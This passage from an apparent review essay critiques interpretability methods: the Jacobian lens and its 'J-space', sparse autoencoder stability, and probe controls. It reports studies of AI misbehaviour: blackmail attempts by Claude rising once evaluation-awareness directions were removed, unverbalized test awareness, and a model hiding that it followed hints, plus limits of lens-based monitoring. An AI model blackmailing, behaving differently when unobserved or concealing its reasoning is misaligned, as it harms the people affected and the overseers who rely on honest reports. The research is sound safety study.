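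Holding the J-space fixed provides weaker evidence than it seems to. The researchers kept the relevant lens coordinates at their original values at every layer, including the last ones, where the lens vector for a word is almost the same as the word's row in W_U. Fixing the coordinates there would block nearly any route to saying the word.

### Evidence that the construction doesn't explain

Other experiments on report are harder to explain by the choice of directions. When the researchers added the lens vector for "lightning" to the user's message, Claude named lightning at the point where it reported an injected thought, but not earlier in its reply. If the vector had simply pushed Claude towards saying "lightning", the word would have appeared earlier.

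Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed the theory of the global neuronal workspace, prompted another test, which they describe in their review. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the lens direction for "France" from late layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from earlier layers barely affected naming, but Claude failed to avoid the word about five times as often. If the direction only pushed Claude towards saying "France", removing it should have made the word easier to avoid.

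The evidence on evaluation awareness is weaker. In a test scenario where Claude can blackmail an executive, the researchers removed lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses in which Claude wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In his review, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests that the edit may just stop Claude from writing these words, and that a model that hasn't written "this is a test" will continue its text differently. Banning the same words from the output without changing the activations would be a useful comparison.

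The claim that Claude can deliberately hold a concept in the J-space also needs qualifying. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, Claude copied the sentence correctly and the lens showed "orange". But just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling Claude to focus on it raised the rate only a little. Telling Claude the concept was irrelevant brought the rate well below that for a mention alone, which is better evidence of control.

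### The steps of a two-hop question

A model can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" without saying "spider", though it has to identify the animal. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

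The lens's construction doesn't guarantee this result. The lens selects the "spider" direction for its effect on the word "spider", which doesn't require the part of the model that counts legs to use the same direction. The split between the J-space and the remainder is also more informative in this test. But the remainder succeeded on 28% of trials, compared with 5% when the task was naming a concept. This fits the suspicion that the 5% was low partly by construction, although the two tests differ in several other ways.

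When the researchers held the J-space fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. They conclude that the remainder works by recreating the new concept in the J-space at later layers. That is plausible, but holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original concept in place, so the model receives conflicting signals. The remainder may be able to affect the output without going through the J-space, but too weakly to override the original concept there.

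Nanda considers whether such swaps could work even if the model never takes the intermediate step. For example, when asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might represent "something French" and "a capital city" separately and add them to get Paris, without identifying France.

In a toy model, swapping *France* and *China* can change the answer even though *France* was never a step in the calculation. Suppose the model's activations have four entries, for French, Chinese, capital and country. The direction for *France* is (1, 0, 0, 1), for *China* (0, 1, 0, 1), for *Paris* (1, 0, 1, 0) and for *Beijing* (0, 1, 1, 0). If the activation is (1, 0, 1, 0), *Paris* has the highest score. Swapping *France* and *China* turns the activation into (0, 1, 1, 0), and the answer becomes *Beijing*.

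If this were happening in Claude, swapping the answers directly should start to work at the same depth as swapping the countries. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier. Nanda accepts this as evidence against his alternative. But when he and two students repeated the two-hop test on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the intermediates. He suspects their questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris.

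The results from a different prompt are also hard to explain with the alternative. Claude saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, was told whether the last outcome made it happy or sad, and had to choose again. The lens showed "repeat" or "switch", and swapping the two reversed Claude's choice. The word "switch" is no closer to B than to A, so the model has to combine it with the last choice. Nanda could not think of a good alternative explanation.

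Nanda's team otherwise had mixed results when replicating the work on Qwen. The multilingual and spelling-error tests worked, and the swaps for naming a concept had a weak effect in the right direction. The tests on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says may be because his team made mistakes or because the model was weaker.

### Tasks that don't need the J-space

According to global workspace theory, the brain does routine processing without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same division in Claude. They gave it a Spanish passage and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked, Claude said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a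 French sentence.

The researchers found a similar division in how Claude keeps track of line length. When Claude continued a passage with line breaks in the right places, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect. When they asked Claude for the length of the line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from F to S.

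This is some of the best evidence in the paper. Claude uses the line length in every version of the task but converts it into a word-like form only when the question requires it. In the last version, Claude never has to say the number, which also rules out the simplest way the lens's construction could have produced the result.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words that Claude was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text, but it got worse on translation, analogies and summaries.

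The unaffected tasks may not be the "automatic" ones. Translation can be routine for a language model, and some multiple-choice questions take thought. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the division isn't always intuitive, and suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that is independent of the J-space. But then automatic processing would bypass the J-space by definition, and this would no longer be a discovery. Testing the claim requires a way to identify automatic tasks in advance, which they acknowledge they don't have.

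### Does the model broadcast these directions?

If the J-space is a workspace, many parts of the model should also read from it and write to it. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each feed-forward block responds to a change along a given direction. In the middle layers, the blocks responded about ten times as strongly to lens vectors as to random directions. They responded no more strongly to the output directions of single neurons than to random directions.

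Butlin and colleagues object that we should expect the lens to find directions with large effects inside the model, whatever the reason for those effects. The algebra supports their objection. Suppose that changes to the first entry of an activation affect the final activation three times as much as changes to the second. A word whose row in W_U is (0.6, 0.8) then has the lens vector (1.8, 0.8), which gives more weight to the first entry. A change of length 1 along this vector changes the final activation by about 2.8, compared with about 2.2 for a typical random direction. This calculation doesn't depend on which word the row belongs to, or on whether it belongs to a word.

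A good control would replace the rows of W_U with random rows and pass those through J. This would keep the lens's bias toward influential directions but remove the vocabulary. If the random rows also produced vectors with a tenfold response, we could attribute the result to J rather than to words.

Gurnee and colleagues tested attention heads, which carry information between positions, by comparing the lens vectors with a rotated copy of the whole set. The rotation keeps the angles between the vectors but points them in new directions. Some heads copied the lens vectors strongly and faithfully, and no head copied the rotated vectors nearly as well. The angles between the vectors therefore can't explain the result. The lens's selection of influential directions still could, because the rotated vectors no longer point in those directions.

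The researchers also switched off the 1% of heads that best carried lens vectors. The rate at which Claude reported an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads caused no drop. Since the injected concept was itself a lens vector, we should expect roughly this result if they identified the heads correctly. More surprisingly, little else changed. Claude's top next-token prediction differed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

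### Who did what to whom

A list of active words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-space treats concepts as a loose collection, and *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested what this leaves out. The study used pairs of sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor", varied the grammar and word order, and trained linear probes to predict whether a given person was acting or being acted on. The table shows the probes' accuracy at the end of the sentence; guessing would give 0.50.

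| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder outside the J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace with 16 dimensions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component with 16 words | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Almost all the information about roles is in the remainder, and probes recover roles slightly less well from the J-space component than from a small random slice of the activation. More flexible probes gave the same ranking. Dawlah and colleagues point out that this seriously limits the lens's use for monitoring models, since a list of active words would look the same whether the model was planning to trick its user or the user was planning to trick the model.

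The model's workspace, if it has one, could still represent roles. The vocabulary has a token for "doctor" but none for "doctor as the one acting", so the J-space has no obvious way to distinguish a doctor who acts from one who is acted on. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a real workspace might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that something happens to. The probe result doesn't show whether the model lacks such a representation or only the dictionary does.

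Dawlah and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at one layer. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on questions about roles fell from 0.990 to 0.740 when they edited the activation at the person's name, and removing a random subspace did almost no damage specific to roles. On the other two models, they found no damage specific to roles. So on one model the J-space matters for a task even though a probe can barely read the relevant information from it. The reason isn't clear, though that model is the only one of the three trained to follow instructions.

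In this test on Qwen, removing the lens directions changed the activation about five times as much as removing the random subspace did. Directions chosen because they are active will often carry more of the activation than random ones, so in other ablation studies too, removing a random subspace of the same size can change the activation too little to be a fair comparison.

Their steering experiments are less informative. Pushing activations along a fitted role direction changed the model's answers, but its effects for the two roles were no different from those of control pushes. As a check, they swapped the lens directions for two professions, which barely changed the output of any of the three models. They edited only one layer at a time, whereas Gurnee and colleagues often swapped concepts across a band of layers, so the edits may have been too weak to produce a detectable effect.

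### As a detector

If the J-space contained most of what a model could report, reading it should reveal thoughts that the model does not state. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the Jacobian lens nor the other interpretability methods tested could reliably detect when a model had recognised an evaluation without saying so.

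An independent researcher tested whether the lens adds anything to reading the transcript, using a Qwen2.5-7B model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, and a simple method based on word frequencies in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the researcher had set in advance. This is one small test, but more studies should include a baseline like this. Some of what the lens shows may be available from the text alone, even when words like "fake" and "secretly" look like a glimpse of hidden thoughts.

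### What also appears without the lens

The lens's output becomes readable about 38% of the way through Claude, but most of Gurnee and colleagues' evidence that a workspace begins there comes from statistics of the lens itself. One experiment does not rely on these statistics. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and gradually changed the proportions. At each layer, they measured how far the activation lay along the line between the activations for each country alone.

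In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for this kind of test because a sudden all-or-nothing response is a sign of conscious access in the brain. The jump doesn't depend on the lens, so something seems to change in Claude at that depth. However, a model could settle on one interpretation of its input without having a workspace. The layers also divided less cleanly in Nanda's replication on Qwen, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle.

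Independent evidence also supports the lens's readings of intermediate steps. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top-ranked number changed from 21 to 42 to 49 at successively later layers. Copying activations from one run to another confirmed this order. Nanda says the paper's appendix also repeats the test with concept vectors made by subtracting average activations, and that these work at the same layers as the lens vectors. He considers this strong support because it rules out many ways the lens could have produced the result.

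The paper's "template lens", which involves no derivatives, provides a further check. To get a vector for a word, the researchers averaged Claude's activations just before the word would appear in several hundred short passages, subtracted the average for other words, and adjusted for the directions in which activations vary most. This method also works for words of more than one token. On two-hop questions with single-token intermediates, swaps with these vectors worked about as well as swaps with the Jacobian lens. With multi-token intermediates, only the Jacobian lens did much worse. For instance, replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" using the template lens changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

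The use of intermediate concepts therefore doesn't depend on the Jacobian. But the tokenizer partly determines what falls inside the J-space, which leaves out long words that the model seems to use in the same way as short ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model's shared representations are especially word-like, because a language model can act only by producing words. That may be true, but we can't use the template lens to test it, because the lens still starts from a list of words and will find word-like representations in any case.

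Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single connected system, with shared rules for what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this system also joins separate modules by broadcasting to all of them, as in the global workspace theory of the brain. They find strong support for the weakest claim and some signs of a connected system, but they aren't convinced that one exists.

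The lens didn't create the intermediate steps, since they can also be found with average-difference vectors, and the tests on Spanish and line length are hard to explain without some representation that several tasks share. But the workspace's size, its capacity in words and its exclusion of roles do come from the lens, as does some unknown part of the advantage in verbal report and broadcasting. The evidence for a single connected system rests mostly on those properties.

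## Do sparse autoencoders find features or impose them?

A lens that scores vocabulary tokens can't directly show a concept that has no token of its own. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't have this limit, because they learn their directions from the activations. But the training objective, the dictionary size and even the random seed also affect which directions an SAE learns, which casts doubt on many researchers' hope that SAEs would recover the features a model really uses. The usual quality scores also stay high when researchers randomise the model or half of the SAE.

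### What the training rewards

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of nonnegative numbers, one for each latent. The decoder multiplies each number by that latent's direction and adds up the results to get an approximation of h, written ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets weak values to zero. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the approximation. In the standard version, training adjusts both to minimise

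‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of z, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses, and it discourages the SAE from using many latents at once. Some newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

Neither term in the loss measures whether the model uses a direction. Suppose a model represents German text along (1, 0) and legal text along (0, 1), so that German legal text has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with two latents can match the two concepts exactly, and it rebuilds (1, 1) with entries of 1 and 1, which sum to 2. An SAE with three latents can give the third latent the direction (0.71, 0.71) and make it the only active latent on German legal text. This rebuilds (1, 1) just as well with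 a single entry of 1.41. The loss is lower, so training favours a "German legal text" latent even though the model represents only two concepts.

The German latent no longer activates on German legal text, although it should. Researchers have found the same problem in real SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes earlier work in which a latent for words starting with L could fail to activate on "lion" because "lion" had its own latent.

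### From top examples to a label

Researchers now mostly use a language model to label a latent from the texts that activate it most. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses a typical procedure. One model receives up to 15 of a latent's top texts and writes a short description. Another model receives the description and 100 texts, half of which activate the latent, and has to pick out those that do. The latent's interpretability score is this second model's accuracy, which would be 0.5 if it guessed.

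A high score means that the description predicts when the latent is active on texts like those used for scoring, but it may not hold for other texts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for single neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, before SAEs became popular. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described events and began with a date, while the sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

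Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences from four datasets. They didn't know whether a set contained random sentences or the ones with the highest activations for a neuron or random direction. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

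Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons why a direction can seem to mean different things in different datasets. Sentences from different datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and have something in common, but which cluster they come from depends on the dataset. Annotators also differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns.

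Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. The researchers split each dataset's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. But researchers can't tell which directions these are from one dataset's top sentences. The same problem could affect SAE latents, so researchers should test a label on a different kind of text from the text used to choose it.

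### Each architecture assumes a geometry

The choice of σ also limits what a latent can represent. In a ReLU autoencoder, the standard design, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model places *cold*, *warm* and *hot* in that order along a line. Any ReLU latent that is active on *warm* must also be active on *cold* or *hot*, so no latent can represent *warm* alone.

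Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out such assumptions for several designs in *Projecting Assumptions*. They also propose SpaDE, which activates latents according to how close the activation is to a set of learned points.

| Design | Where a latent can be active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU (which adds a learned threshold for each latent) | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each concept from the others |
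| TopK | Within certain ranges of angle | Concepts differ by angle, and all need the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Concepts lie at a distance from one another |

They tested this on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. When a flat boundary could separate a cluster from the rest, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1, meaning no false alarms or misses. When no flat boundary could, their scores never exceeded 0.5. In another test, the points within each of five clusters varied along 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so a single k could not suit all five.

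SpaDE did well on both tests, but Hindupur and colleagues designed it for the two properties that the tests varied. Its results on DINOv2, a real image model, are more informative. Some of its latents perfectly matched a class of image, such as French horns or petrol pumps, and its best latents matched the classes better than the other designs' best latents did. But the classes are human categories, and the model may divide images differently. Hindupur and colleagues argue that different designs find different concepts, so a concept's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it. They don't claim that SpaDE is the best design.

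### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Because latents come in no particular order, the researchers used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

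When SAEs with about 32,000 latents were trained on one layer of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, they shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared about 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the proportion of latents found in just one of them. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

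Latents that appeared in only one SAE were less interpretable on average, but many had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. So a convincing label doesn't show that another training run would find the same latent.

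One possible reason is that some concepts need more than one dimension. Earlier work found that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. One SAE could represent such a circle with three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. If activations are spread evenly around the circle, both SAEs have the same loss, but the closest latents from the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count none of them as shared. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes this way of capturing a curved concept, with a group of latents that spans the space containing it.

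Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

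Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents more often responded to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in the labels of 39% of unstable latents, compared with 11% of stable ones.

The unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, as in the circle example. To test whether this could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, and the 20 in only about a quarter of runs. They caution that this is only one possible cause of unstable latents.

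Stability across seeds is useful evidence, but it rules out only errors that depend on the seed. The "German legal text" latent would probably reappear with every seed, because it lowers the loss whatever the starting point. Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. In the same GPT-2 layer, 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU autoencoder with about as many active latents as the TopK one, but the ReLU autoencoder explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

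SAEs can also learn similar latents because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection. They suspect that this helped another team match latents across layers. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that the archetypal SAE, a design known for its stability, owed that stability to shared initial weights.

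Two SAEs that start from the same weights could look alike partly because neither has moved far from them. Korznikov and colleagues found that in one of their JumpReLU autoencoders, most decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting points after 10% of training. By then the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, close to its final 86%.

Brzozowski and Chung's remedy is to force the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. This made SAEs trained with different seeds more alike and improved reconstruction. But it works partly by reducing the number of possible solutions, so some of the agreement may come from the constraint.

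Paulo and Belrose reasonably conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model uses. A researcher who wants a direction that tracks legal citations may not care that another SAE would divide legal text differently. Such differences matter much more to someone who hopes to check every feature in a model for signs of lying, since one SAE may lack a latent that another would have found.

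### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

If SAE scores measure what a model has learned, they should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

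| Version | Weights in the layers | Input vectors for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own weights before training | Untrained |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Random, with the trained vectors' mean and variance |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Trained |
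| Control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token appears |

They used TopK autoencoders with 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries, and allowed 32 latents to be active at a time. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model label them. In the main test, a language model saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent.

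In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model overlapped with those for the three randomised versions, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found a clear gap in one-layer transformers. But researchers mostly want to use SAEs on large models, where the scores differed least.

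Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, without deciding between them. One is that text already has sparse structure, and random layers preserve it. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse features along new directions. The other explanation is that random networks add sparse structure. When they passed either word vectors or random noise vectors through a random two-layer network, SAEs could rebuild the outputs more sparsely than the inputs.

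The control supports the first explanation, at least for the interpretability scores. It keeps the trained layers but scores near chance, while models with random layers score well. Unlike the control, those models receive a consistent input vector for each token. The scores may therefore mostly reflect how easily an SAE can recognise particular tokens.

The latents support this. In Pythia-6.9B at Step 0, before training, one latent was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". Latents like these are easy to label and score well. In later layers, the trained model's latents responded to a wider range of tokens, while most latents in the randomised models still responded to only one or a few. Some of the trained model's latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Average scores hide this difference. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs find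 nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Automatic labelling may partly explain these results. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter summarises replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but gave this as a partial explanation. This view fits the findings of Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Labels could still score highly, but few latents reappeared with other seeds, so comparing seeds exposed a difference that was not visible in the label scores.

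### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check an SAE's latents against, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, which researchers don't know for a real model.

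When all the features were equally common, three of the four sparse autoencoder designs tested explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. A feature counted as found if a latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. One of the three, BatchTopK, limits the number of active latents across a batch of activations instead of for each activation, and it found 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the 3,200.

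Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. So an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features, particularly the rare ones.

TopK's 99.9% shows that an SAE can find the right features in favourable conditions. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that this success is limited to their artificial data, because TopK's advantage disappeared when they compared it with partly random SAEs on a real model. But that comparison used benchmark scores that they think can't detect whether an SAE has found real features. If they are right, the scores can't tell us whether TopK found the real model's features. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark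 with correlated features, which are more realistic.

### Trained autoencoders against partly random ones

For the comparison on real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part stayed random. The frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random directions throughout training. The soft-frozen-decoder SAE can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random encoder directions and learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

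Besides interpretability, the evaluation included two tests of whether latents match concepts. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies them. Causal editing swaps selected latents between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

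In the paper's main comparison, the partly random SAEs scored close to the fully trained ones, with 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for causal editing. The table gives fuller results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
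|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing and the 0.73 for editing come from different versions of the partly random SAE, and no single version matches the trained SAE on everything. Picking the best of three for each test makes the partly random SAEs look stronger than any one of them is. Across the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. "Match" therefore overstates the overall result, although the gaps are often small.

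These SAEs also learn a good deal. The labels depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and both frozen-decoder versions train their encoders freely. Latents are less interpretable when the encoder is frozen at random values, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder still lets latents move substantially towards features. Suppose a latent starts at a random direction u, and the model has a feature along a perpendicular direction f, with both of length 1. The latent can move to 0.8u + 0.6f, which keeps the required cosine of 0.8 with u and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large step towards the feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting point has essentially no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature,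 but a latent may not need to be that close to be useful.

This freedom is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, which limits the cosine with f to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. With tens of thousands of latents, a test that searches for the best ones can find some that work even if none corresponds closely to a feature. This supports the paper's narrower conclusion that the benchmarks can't establish that an SAE has found real features. The paper presents its results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not as a verdict against SAEs.

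Other tasks separate trained SAEs from random ones more clearly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match related items in fields such as formal mathematics and code. It compares a trained SAE with a random encoder that has the same number of latents (131,072) and the same sparsity, giving more weight to rarely active latents in both. Using success criteria set in advance, it found the trained SAE significantly ahead in 16 of 17 comparisons. In formal mathematics, the trained SAE led by 0.10 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means the right match always comes first.

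This is good evidence that trained latents contain useful information that random ones lack. But a fully random encoder is a weaker baseline than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained SAEs, and the useful information could still come more from the text than from the model's processing. Repeating the matching tasks with an SAE trained on a randomised model, as Heap and colleagues trained theirs, would show how much of the advantage depends on what the model has learned.

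## When does a probe show what the model represents?

Researchers choose a probe's labels before training it, whereas they name a sparse autoencoder's latents afterward. A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the model represents, but it can also come from the probe's own computation, cues in the text or a narrow choice of labels.

### Where accuracy can come from

A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the entries of the activation h. A nonlinear probe usually adds a layer of hidden units, where W₁ and W₂ are learned weights and the function g sets negative values to zero:

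scores = W₂ g(W₁h).

The hidden units in a nonlinear probe let it combine facts that the model represents separately. Suppose one entry of h is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and another is −1 if the sentence contains "not" and 1 otherwise. The sentiment is the product of the two entries. No linear probe can compute this product, but a nonlinear one can learn it and predict sentiment with perfect accuracy, even if the model never combines the two entries.

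Surface features of the text, such as punctuation, can also predict the label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that a latent active mainly on punctuation separated texts by people from texts by ChatGPT with an AUROC of 0.82. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The latent could do this because the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often.

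The choice of labels can also affect what a probe appears to show. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither", to "true" and "false". One probe trained only on true and false statements sorted "neither" statements into those two classes, even with an added procedure for handling uncertain cases.

### Random tags as a control

The best-known check on the probe itself comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, using 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared, so that "the" might always count as a verb. Grammar is no help here, and the probe has to memorise a tag for each word. They defined

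selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have memorised them, though this doesn't prove that it did. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

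Measuring selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

The same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags using the first layer and 65.2% using the second, presumably because words are harder to identify from the second layer. If so, the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own method scored 74.5% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

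### Untrained networks and description length

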